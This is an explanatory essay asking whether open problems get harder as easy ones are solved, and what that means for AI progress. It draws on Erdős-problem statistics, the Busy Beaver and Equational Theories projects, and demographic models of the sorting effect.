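# Do open problems get harder as the easy ones are solved, and what would that mean for AI progress?

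## The low-hanging-fruit argument and what it assumes

An open problem is a precisely stated question whose answer nobody knows at a given date. Mathematics has thousands of them, and some are collected in public lists. One list, which Thomas Bloom put online in 2023, contains problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems have solved some of them since late 2025.

People and machines working through a set of problems tend to solve the easy ones first. Many observers infer that the rest will be harder and that progress will slow, which is the low-hanging-fruit argument. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Terence Tao, a mathematician who set up a public record of AI results on the Erdős problems, whether AI had picked the low-hanging fruit and was now at a plateau. "It does seem so," Tao replied. AI had helped to solve about fifty problems, some six hundred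 were left, and models had stopped finding solutions entirely on their own, though they had started again by September. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on 68 open Erdős problems that its designers picked for their interest and difficulty, found that a current model could solve a few of them without human help.

### The argument in four steps

1. The problems in a stock differ in difficulty.
2. Solvers solve the easiest ones first.
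3. The problems that remain are therefore harder on average, and the next solution costs more than the last.
4. So, with the same effort, progress slows.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 can hold even though nobody knows in advance which problems are easy. Tao compares mathematicians to climbers in the dark among walls of unknown height. Even mathematicians who pick problems at random will solve the easy ones first, because attempts on them succeed more often.

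Step 3 holds when one solver works through a closed list of problems with fixed methods. Step 4 depends on those conditions lasting, and most of the disagreement about AI is over whether they do.

### Lists of problems, and research on AI itself

People apply the argument to two different things. The first is a stock of problems that someone else has posed, such as Erdős's list, where the question is how many AI can solve. Solving an Erdős problem barely changes the AI that solved it. Tao points out that a model doesn't retain what it just did when a new session starts, and that its work makes up at most a tiny fraction of the training data for the next generation of models.

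The other is research on AI, where the fruit is better training methods, more efficient algorithms and the like. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues in a single clause that conventional research needs ever more human effort for each improvement "as research becomes more difficult". The claim goes back to economists who measured research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, and found that it was falling.

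But AI research differs from work on a list of conjectures because a better AI can do more of the next round of research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh this feedback against the diminishing returns from picking the low-hanging fruit first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* expresses the balance as one number, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Two things lower r: improvements that get harder to find, and researchers who work in parallel and get in each other's way.

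So the remaining problems can get harder, as the low-hanging-fruit argument assumes, while progress accelerates. A stall on the Erdős list would also be weak evidence about r, because a solver may fail on six hundred conjectures in combinatorics and number theory and still be good at making training runs cheaper.

### Difficulty depends on the solver

Here, "difficulty" means the effort a given solver needs to solve a problem with given methods, so it changes when the solver or the methods change.

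Tao compares AI tools to jumping machines that can clear two metres. Set loose in a mountain range, they find all the walls below that height and then can go no further. "Maybe the next time there's a big advance in the models," Tao told Patel, the machines would clear a few more walls. The September test fit this pattern. *FrontierMath Erdős* gave every model the same 68 problems, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem, and only the newest solved any.

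Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn the picture into an equation. Both work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They wrote the model for AI research, though it fits any stock of discoveries. For them a low-hanging apple is whatever the AI agent finds easy. A share $\lambda$ of the apples hangs within the agent's reach, and humans can reach all of them. Humans find apples at rate $r_H$ and agents at rate $r_A$, and $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on each. Then

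$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and the agent pick. The second covers the high ones, which only humans pick. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.3 and that humans do nothing. The agent clears the low apples fast, and the share of apples left falls towards 70% and stays there, however long the agent runs. This is a *plateau*, a state in which more effort of the present kind solves nothing more. Other kinds of effort could still make progress, since a new model with $\lambda$ at 0.5 would start picking again at once, and humans could still pick the remaining apples.

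In this model, it is also hard to measure an agent by what it adds. An agent that starts on a tree only humans have picked will find a lot of fruit, but a second run of the same agent will find much less because the first run took what it could reach. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent may match one human over a week of work even though two agents would fall short of two humans.

### A worked example

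The *solve rate* is the share of attempted problems that a solver solves, and it means little without the solver, the budget and the number of problems attempted. It also depends on what counts as solved. Many AI campaigns rely on Lean, a computer language and checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out.

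Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and one solver who tries all the unsolved ones every month. The solver has a 20% chance per month of solving each of 200 problems and a 0.5% chance per month of solving each of the other 800. These chances never change.

In month 1 the solver can expect 40 solutions from the easy group (20% of 200) and 4 from the hard group (0.5% of 800). That makes 44 out of 1,000, a solve rate of 4.4%. After twelve months the easy group has shrunk to 200 × 0.8¹², or about 14 problems, and the hard group to 800 × 0.995¹², or about 753. In month 13 the solver can expect 2.7 solutions from the easy group and 3.8 from the hard group, or about 6.5 from the remaining 767 problems.

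| Month | Easy problems left at the start | Hard problems left at the start | Expected solutions | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 44 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 102 | 788 | 24 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 52 | 776 | 14 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 14 | 753 | 6.5 | 0.85% |
| 25 | 1 | 709 | 3.7 | 0.53% |

The solve rate falls because easy problems are the first to leave the *remaining set*, the problems still unsolved after each round. This is the *sorting effect*. No problem has become harder, but somebody who saw only the last column might think that the problems had become five times as hard within a year.

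*Depletion* is the stronger claim that the next discovery takes more effort because people have already made the easier ones. In the example the two go together, since the solver needs about 23 attempts per solution in month 1 and about 118 in month 13. But that increase applies to this solver on this list. If there is a second list of 1,000 untouched problems, the solver can switch to it and find solutions at the original rate. To infer depletion in a whole field from a falling solve rate, one has to show that there is no second list and no better solver.

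Suppose a better solver arrives at the start of month 13, with a 5% chance of solving each hard problem and the same chance as before on each easy one. That month it solves about 38 hard problems and 3 easy ones, roughly 40 in total instead of 6 or 7. The solve rate jumps to 5.3%, higher than in month 1, even though a year of work has removed nearly all the easy problems.

To get back to 44 solutions a month, the solver's chance of solving a hard problem would have to rise from 0.5% to about 5.5%, an elevenfold increase in a year. If that chance only doubled, the solver would produce about 10 solutions in month 13, and a chart of monthly solutions would show a decline even though the solver had improved.

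### The general form

The mathematics behind the example comes from demography. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) studied populations whose members die or otherwise leave at different rates. The members at highest risk leave first, so the rate for the whole population can fall while each member's rate stays constant. In one of their cases, ex-convicts reoffend less often the longer they have been out of prison. Individuals could be gradually reforming, but the same curve appears if there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate.

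Another of their cases is very close to research. Over a century, it took more and more drilling to discover a given amount of oil. "Are geologists becoming more incompetent?" they ask. More likely the biggest and most accessible fields "die" first, and this selection can outpace the geologists' growing skill. (With oil the sorting effect really is depletion, since the earth holds only one stock.)

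Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, show that when each member of a population has a constant rate, the average rate falls at each moment at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the remaining members. If all the rates are the same, the average doesn't fall. In the worked example, the starting variance is about 0.0061, and consistent with this, the solve rate drops by about 0.6 percentage points between month 1 and month 2.

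For a full curve one has to assume a shape for the distribution. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers. Let the rates have mean $m$ and variance $v$ at the start. A problem with rate $z$ is still open after time $t$ with probability $e^{-zt}$. The gamma density is proportional to $z^{k-1}e^{-bz}$, with $k = m^2/v$ and $b = m/v$. Multiply it by $e^{-zt}$ and the result is again a gamma density, with the same $k$ and with $b+t$ in place of $b$. Its mean is $k/(b+t)$, so the rate among the remaining problems is

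$$\frac{m}{1+(v/m)\,t}.$$

Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, give this result in slightly different notation and credit it to Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979). They favour the gamma distribution because it is easy to work with and takes many shapes, but the difficulty of open problems need not follow it.

The choice of shape matters most late in the curve. With the mean and variance of the worked example (0.044 and 0.0061 per month), the formula gives a rate of about 1.7% after a year and 1.0% after two. The rate for the two-group list can never fall below 0.5%, the rate of its hard group, but the gamma curve has no such floor and passes 0.5% after about 56 months. On the same assumptions, half the problems are solved after roughly 57 months, and halving the remainder takes about 500 months more. In this *long tail of hard cases*, solutions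 keep coming, but each takes a multiple of the effort that earlier ones took.

A long tail and a plateau can look alike for many months. If the 800 hard problems had no chance of being solved, progress would plateau, and the expected number of solutions in month 1 would be 40 instead of 44. In month 13 it would be 2.7 instead of 6.5, a difference that random variation in a single month could hide. The difference would become clear only around month 25, when the expected number would be 0.2 instead of 3.7.

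Solve rates can also mislead when used to compare solvers. Suppose a second solver has twice the first one's chance on every problem, 40% on easy ones and 1% on hard ones, and starts with a fresh copy of the same list. In month 1 its solve rate is 8.8%, against 4.4% for the first solver. By month 7 its rate has fallen to about 1.5%, below the weaker solver's 1.7%, because it ran out of easy problems sooner. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same crossover in death rates, where a disadvantaged population can appear healthier at old age because its frailest members have already died.

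### Where the argument can fail

If solvers improve quickly enough, step 4 does not follow from step 3. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to bring a burst of discoveries, then sharply diminishing returns until the next generation. If they are right, the low-hanging-fruit argument will appear to hold within each generation. Whether progress slows over several generations depends on how much each one extends the range of solvable problems, and on how many open problems lie in the added range. We can't infer either from the diminishing returns within one generation.

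The worked example treats the problems as independent. In mathematics they often are not, because a proof may introduce a technique or lemma that helps solve other problems. When solving one problem makes others easier, the effect is called *spillover*. If the first year's solutions raised the chance of solving each hard problem from 0.5% to 1.5%, month 13 would bring about 14 solutions, more than twice as many as without spillover but still far below 44. Spillover has to be strong to cancel the sorting effect, and weak spillover is easy to miss. Cunningham and Shetty leave spillover out of their equation but note that in reality human discoveries create opportunities for agents to make more.

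**New problems.** A list that keeps growing doesn't necessarily get harder on average. If 40 new easy problems and 4 new hard ones arrived every month in the example, the solve rate would stay at 4.4%. The Erdős list does grow. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke counted 1,105 problems on October 31, 2025, of which 685 were open. About three months later, Feng, Trinh and colleagues counted 1,179 in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), with 483 solved and 696 unsolved. The number of unsolved problems rose slightly while AI was attracting unusual attention to the list.

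Most of those additions, though, were problems from Erdős's scattered writings that Bloom's index had not yet included, and that source will run out. It is less clear whether mathematicians can keep posing *good* problems fast enough. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in September, Tao warned that people are now mining the fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that such problems may become scarce. Tao also feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a mass of AI effort to solve it first. That would shrink the public stock of problems even if mathematics became no harder.

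The low-hanging-fruit argument assumes that open problems have resisted attempts to solve them, but many have received little attention. According to Sawhney and Sellke, "open" on the Erdős list means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find it. Feng and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 problems with that label and settled 13, of which 8 already had a solution in the literature. They concluded that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty" and that the right expert could have readily solved any of them. Tao's impression was that almost all of the fifty or so problems that AI had helped to solve by March 2026 had essentially no literature. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his observation that the more of the work AI did, the simpler the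 solution tended to be. Part of the reason is that automated systems are well suited to trying obscure problems in bulk.

A burst of solutions to neglected problems makes AI look stronger than it is, because those problems were easy and nobody had tried them. For the same reason, the lull that follows makes the remaining problems look as if they had suddenly become harder, when the solver has only run out of neglected ones. But once a capable system has seriously attempted all 700 problems, "open" means that a problem has resisted at least that solver at that budget.

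## Two campaigns in which every case was counted: Busy Beaver machines and equational laws

Nobody knows how many open problems mathematics has, so any figure for the share that is easy is a guess. Two recent projects avoided this difficulty because each started from a complete list of its problems. One group of researchers, most of them outside academia, worked through 181,385,789 tiny computer programs. Another worked through 22,028,942 possible implications between algebraic laws. Both groups recorded which cases each method settled and what it took to settle the last ones.

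### Five states

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head that sits over one cell, and a handful of internal states. A table fixes what the machine does for each combination of state and symbol. This one has two states:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
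| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, halts after six steps and leaves four 1s behind. Some two-state machines never halt, but those that do halt take at most six steps. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó posed the Busy Beaver problem, the problem of finding this maximum, S(n), for machines with any number n of states. S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. Each new value therefore needs its own proof.

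Experts have been too pessimistic about those proofs before. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution twenty years later. In 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the running time of a machine found the year before. The online collaboration bbchallenge proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which was checked with Coq, a proof checker comparable to Lean.

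There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. The proof fills in an instruction only when a run reaches it, and it skips machines that differ only in the names of their states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. About 48 million of them halt, which can be shown by running them. The hard part is proving that the other 133 million run forever.

| Method | Machines settled | Machines left |
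|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 175,373,810 | 6,011,979 |
| n-gram method | 6,005,142 | 6,837 |
| Repeated-word method | 6,577 | 260 |
| Certificates built from finite automata | 40 | 220 |
| Long simulation of machines that halt | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 24 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

(The order is slightly simplified, because the proof runs some methods several times with different settings.)

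Loop detection settled 97% of the machines. If a machine returns to an earlier state with the same tape, or with the same pattern shifted along the tape, it will repeat forever. Simulating 130 steps was enough for nearly all of the machines settled this way. Other methods then settled some of the remaining machines, and a later loop-detection pass with a limit of 4,100 steps settled another 55,545. Two machines needed a limit of 1,050,000 steps.

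Most of the other methods prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations (tape contents, head position and state) that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and that the machine can never leave. The set can be much larger than the set of configurations the machine visits, as long as a computer can check those three conditions. The methods differ in how they describe the set. The n-gram method, for example, uses short strings of neighbouring cells.

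The n-gram method settled 3,291,498 machines with its first setting and 855 with its eleventh. Contributors then had to choose settings for individual machines, which settled another 1,413. After that, the repeated-word method, which describes the tape differently, settled 96% of the remaining machines, though very few were left by then. Within each method the returns fell steeply, as the sorting effect predicts, but a new method could again settle a large share because its designers had built it for exactly the machines that were left.

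### The last thirteen machines

Thirteen five-state machines, one in 14 million, needed individual proofs. Five of them run two binary counters, one at each end of the tape, and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment. Another, Skelet #1, enters a loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each round of the loop takes more than eight billion steps. Direct simulation could never have reached the loop, so contributors found it with a simulator that skips over long stretches of predictable behaviour.

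The last machine to be settled was Skelet #17, which manipulates a growing list of numbers and halts only if the first two become zero while all the others are even. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) gives a proof on paper that this never happens. The pseudonymous contributor mxdys wrote a different proof in Coq, which takes up almost 7,000 of the about 38,000 lines in the whole five-state proof. Lines of code measure effort only crudely, but by that count this one machine out of 181 million took nearly a fifth of the work.

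Progress was just as uneven in calendar time. In 2003 the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, released a program that he said left only 43 five-state machines undecided. The claim was hard to check because the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, but it has held up well. All thirteen of the final machines were either among his 43 or among those he had marked as solved by hand. Georgiev alone had apparently got within a few dozen machines of the end, and finishing took another 21 years. Few people worked on the problem for much of that time, so the delay reflects neglect as well as difficulty. Organised work began only when Tristan Stérin launched bbchallenge in 2022, and it took two years.

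Computing power never limited progress at this stage. The finished proof compiles in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Some of the automata certificates had taken weeks to find, but a certificate is quick to check once found.

### Six states

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. The bbchallenge wiki has a list of undecided machines that goes back to May 2023, and its main page on the problem, *BB(6)*, has the latest count.

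| Date | Undecided six-state machines |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 28 May 2024 | 18,560 |
| Later in 2024 | 12,325 (some equivalent machines removed) |
| January 2026 | 1,314 (up to equivalence) |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 (up to equivalence) |

"Up to equivalence" means that machines with essentially the same behaviour count once. Without that rule, the October figure is 1,303, or about one machine in 25 million.

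Contributors had built tools for the last unsolved five-state machines, and running those tools on the six-state list cut it by 80%, from 181,851 machines to 35,788. The list has kept shrinking since then, but by fewer machines each month. Between 2024 and January 2026 it lost more than 500 a month, though part of that came from a change in how people counted. In the first ten months of 2026 it lost about 75 a month. The slowdown is much milder in proportion to the list's size, since the list still more than halved in 2026.

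As with five states, new ideas have helped more than extra effort with existing methods. One contributor ran an existing program with much heavier settings on the 2,728 machines then undecided, and solved 11. Later, when 1,534 remained, a new method by mxdys solved 113 on its first application. The community devoted October 2025 to the few undecided machines with three states and three symbols. The bbchallenge wiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2025), reported that the month had cleared up some earlier results but settled no further machines.

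### Antihydra

In June 2024 contributors noticed that one of the undecided six-state machines, now called Antihydra, was carrying out a simple arithmetical process. Start with the number 8. If the number is even, multiply it by 3/2. If it is odd, multiply it by 3/2 and round down. The sequence begins

$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ 202,\ 303,\ \ldots$$

Antihydra keeps a counter that starts at zero, goes up by 2 for each even number in the sequence and goes down by 1 for each odd one. It halts if it reaches an odd number when the counter is at zero. So it halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

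This resembles the Collatz problem, open since the 1930s, which asks whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Both rules are simple, but whether a number far along the sequence is even or odd depends on everything before it, and mathematicians have no general technique for proving how that pattern behaves over an infinite run. Running the machine for longer can't prove that it never halts.

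Almost nobody doubts the answer. Suppose that even and odd numbers come up like the two sides of a fair coin, and let $q$ be the probability that the counter ever drops one below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to drop three times, so

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q^3, \qquad q = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

With the counter past a billion, the coin-toss model gives a chance of ever halting equal to 0.618 raised to a power of more than a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put it below $10^{-224{,}000{,}000}$. They say that Antihydra "probviously" runs forever, using John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". But the sequence isn't random, so the model proves nothing about it. Such models have predicted with certainty that some machines would halt, and people later proved that those machines never do.

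The community calls machines like this Cryptids. Its list for six states now has about twenty entries, including a family of 16 related machines. Some Cryptids probably halt, and another has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting. To find S(6), someone would have to determine whether each one halts. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody ever will, but note that such predictions have a poor record.

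None of the five-state machines is a Cryptid, which Blanchard and colleagues call surprising and lucky. In 2003, 43 machines were still undecided, and nobody could tell from that count whether these were merely laborious to settle or as hard as the Collatz problem. People found out by studying the machines one at a time.

### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, partly to see how a large group of strangers could do mathematics together with the help of machines. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The Equational Theories Project*.

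The project deals with operations that combine two elements of a set into one, written $x \diamond y$. A law is an equation that has to hold for all elements, such as the commutative law $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$. One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. The commutative law implies

$$x \diamond (y \diamond z) = (y \diamond z) \diamond x,$$

because one can swap $x$ with the whole of $y \diamond z$. It does not imply the associative law, $x \diamond (y \diamond z) = (x \diamond y) \diamond z$. Averaging two numbers is a counterexample. The order doesn't matter, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1, while averaging the average of 0 and 0 with 4 gives 2.

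There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and so 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. More than fifty contributors settled every one of them by 14 April 2025, with proofs in Lean. (The figures below also include the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself.)

| Result | How contributors settled it | Implications |
|---|---|---|
| True | Simple rewriting, and what follows from it | about 4 million |
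| True | Mostly automated theorem provers | about 4.2 million |
| False | Trying every operation on sets of up to four elements | 13,632,566 |
| False | Other constructions, many of them automated | about 223,000 |
| False | Delicate constructions made for the case at hand | perhaps two dozen |

The true implications were easy to prove with the right software. Contributors needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of them, because the rest followed by chaining implications or by reversing the order of the operation's inputs. Prover9, an old theorem prover that does not use machine learning, can derive all the consequences of almost any law on the list in a second or less.

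The false implications have the longer tail of hard cases. A search through all 4.3 billion operations on two, three or four elements took 165 hours of processor time and refuted 98% of the false implications. (Bolan and colleagues give the share as 96.3%, which doesn't match their own totals.) This settled more than half of the whole project, and only 524 of the operations were needed, because one operation can be a counterexample to thousands of implications. Extending the search to five elements was impractical. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such operations, and at the same speed the search would take more than 5,000 years of processor time, even after leaving out duplicates.

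Contributors went on by looking only at operations with some structure. One family has the form $x \diamond y = ax + by$, with arithmetic modulo a prime. Take the law

$$x = y \diamond (((x \diamond y) \diamond x) \diamond y).$$

The first law does not imply $x = x \diamond x$, because the operation $x + 7y$ modulo 11 obeys the first law but turns $x \diamond x$ into $8x$. Nobody could search all operations on eleven elements, but only 121 have the form $ax + by$ modulo 11.

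Some implications have no counterexample in this family, or no finite one. For many of these, contributors used a "greedy" construction. They began with a few entries of an operation table that broke the second law, then extended the table one entry at a time without end, following rules that kept the first law true. Computers could find many of the rules, but some required a person's inspired guess. Other cases needed new tools, such as a way to build larger operations from smaller ones using ideas from cohomology, a branch of algebra.

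The hardest case was to show that the law

$$x = (y \diamond y) \diamond ((y \diamond x) \diamond y)$$

does not imply another law on the list, number 817. Contributors combined several of these techniques, first building the part of the operation that contains the squares $y \diamond y$ and then fitting the rest around it. It took them several months, in a project that lasted about seven, and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Tao kept a daily log during the busiest period and wrote in it less often as progress slowed.

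There is one loose end. The project also asked which implications hold if only finite sets count, and there a single question (together with its mirror image) was still open in December 2025: whether

$$x = y \diamond (x \diamond ((y \diamond x) \diamond y)) \quad\text{implies}\quad x = ((x \diamond x) \diamond x) \diamond x.$$

An infinite counterexample exists. Bolan and colleagues suspect that a finite one does too, but most of their techniques can't produce one. Several times, contributors thought they had proved the implication, but each time they had entered the problem into the software incorrectly.

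### How hard were the last cases?

In both projects, methods that took seconds or hours per batch cleared more than 95% of the cases, and the last few dozen took months of skilled work. But the final cases looked harder while they were open than they do now. One proof in a side project took Prover9 several hours, and with better settings it takes 0.2 seconds. For another implication, a search program couldn't rule out counterexamples with 11 elements in seven hours, so contributors used theory to build one with 232 elements. When they later gave the program a few extra facts that follow from the law, it ruled out size 11 in under a second, and the smallest counterexamples turned out to have 15 elements. In both examples, the hard part was finding out how to set up the search.

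That kind of difficulty disappears with experience, but Antihydra's may not, because no amount of tuning is known to help with Collatz-type problems. The six-state list includes both kinds of difficulty, and its length doesn't show the proportion of each.

The hard cases also stayed roughly the same share of the total as the problem grew. By the time of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, about 2,000 six-state machines had received individual proofs and another thousand or so were undecided. Together these are roughly one machine in ten million, close to the one in 14 million that needed individual proofs with five states. The four-state problem needed no individual proofs, as one would expect at such a rate with only 858,909 machines. A bigger collection has more hard cases simply because it is bigger, and it is less surprising to find some extremely hard ones among 3,000.

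These proportions don't apply to lists like Erdős's. An enumeration includes every trivial case, but mathematicians usually don't write down problems that take five minutes to solve, so the easy 97% would not have made it onto such a list.

### AI's part in 2026

Language models contributed little to either project at first. Contributors to the five-state proof did not use AI even for code completion in Coq, and Blanchard and colleagues describe AI's success in the Equational Theories Project as limited.

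This has changed with the six-state machines. According to the bbchallenge wiki, AI has helped with a substantial portion of the undecided machines, especially the last thousand, and has solved some and written formal proofs automatically. It is hard to tell how much AI sped up the work. The list of undecided machines more than halved between January and October 2026, but people also introduced better methods in that time, including a way to speed up simulations that the wiki's *TMBR* (2026) called very fruitful in February.

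There is a cleaner measurement of how well AI writes formal proofs. In an early test, AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof of the four-state case. In February, Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of all 260, with no human help beyond the prompt, and that 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. The original proofs had been online since 2024, so the test is weak evidence that AI can find new arguments. It does suggest that AI can now do much of the work that made the last five-state machines so laborious to formalise. Antihydra was still on the wiki's list of unsolved Cryptids at the end of October.

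## The Erdős problems: AI on a list of mixed difficulty

Paul Erdős wrote more than a thousand papers and scattered his problems through them, so for decades nobody had a full list of the problems or a record of which were still open. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023, mainly for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he hoped that modern techniques would resolve many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", which would be an example of the sorting effect.

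Some of the problems are central questions in their field, and Erdős posed others in passing. According to The Decoder, Tao thinks the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how many of them are easy and how many are hard.

### How the list changed

escabeche (2024), in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, counted 589 problems in April 2024, of which people had solved 159. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, has tracked the database since September 2025.

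| Date | Problems | Solved | Unsolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | escabeche |
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 | Willems |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | Sawhney and Sellke |
| About 1 February 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

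(The sources differ by a dozen or so problems over what counts as solved.)

From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed status from open to solved, or five to six a month. Some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. From September 2025 to mid-October 2026, there were 177 such changes, about thirteen a month. In the same period the list gained 230 problems, 54 already solved and 176 open. The new open problems almost exactly replaced the solved ones, so the number of unsolved problems, which went from 640 to 645, is not a useful measure of progress on this list.

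It will also never reach zero, because three of the 645 problems can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory.

### Lost solutions and new ones

At first, AI mainly found solutions that already existed. Sawhney, who had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, entered one of the problems and got a reference to a paper that solved it. He and Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then found overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. Scientific American reported that by February 2026, AI tools had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved since October, mostly through this kind of literature search.

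Such finds are useful, but they show only that a model can search. Each one also leaves fewer lost solutions to find.

In December, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, started giving batches of problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that problem 333 was, he believed, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

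By 4 January the pair had a solution to number 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier one. Tao judged that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", though people found similar results with similar proofs. Another January success, number 397, was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 test that China used to select its olympiad team. In November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) described the January solutions as low-hanging fruit and number 728 as a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

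### The sweep of December 2025

Most announcements left out how many problems the solver had attempted. Google DeepMind ran two sweeps that did record it.

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and checked them itself. It put forward 212 as possibly correct, and mathematicians graded those. Twelve were too ambiguous to call. The other 200 divided as follows:

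- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were correct answers to a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly answered the intended question.

Nine of the thirteen solutions were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia itself identified the published solution. In the other four it seems to have found a proof independently, and people later located an earlier one. That leaves four new results, and two of those settle only one part of a problem with several parts. (The paper at first counted five new solutions and eight old ones, and changed this to four and nine in February.)

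At one point the team believed it had nine new results. Five of them turned out to have been preceded by earlier results in the literature, but none of those five had a mathematical error. Checking the literature took longer than checking the proofs.

Counting only new results, Aletheia's success rate on the 700 problems was 0.6%, rather than the 1.9% that counting all thirteen gives. But the model may have been capable of more than the sweep showed. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often misread a technical term and didn't try the problem Erdős meant. People also graded only the answers that had passed its own check, so they would have missed any correct ones among the other 488.

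### The sweep of May 2026

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Lean to check proofs instead. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted every Erdős problem that someone had translated into Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of unsolved problems. It resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, which alternated between a language model and the Lean checker, reproduced all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

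Those few hundred dollars cover only the successful attempt on each statement. If every attempt had cost 300 dollars, the sweep would have cost about 106,000 dollars, or nearly 12,000 for each statement resolved.

The nine successes also represent fewer than nine problems, because some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of the same problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom co-wrote, re-examined the nine and found that they belonged to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four. A fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and the system had settled two of three readings. It had answered two of the three parts of a sixth problem, and only a variant of the seventh.

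Two of the questions had been open since 1970, according to Aarhus University, where one member of the team works. A problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty unless we also know how many people worked on it.

*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a less formal source, is a public log of attempts on open problems, most of them by GPT-5.2 Pro. The idea came from the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili. Its problems come from Bloom's list and the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. Tao roughly estimated that AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded one or two per cent of the time, close to what both sweeps found.

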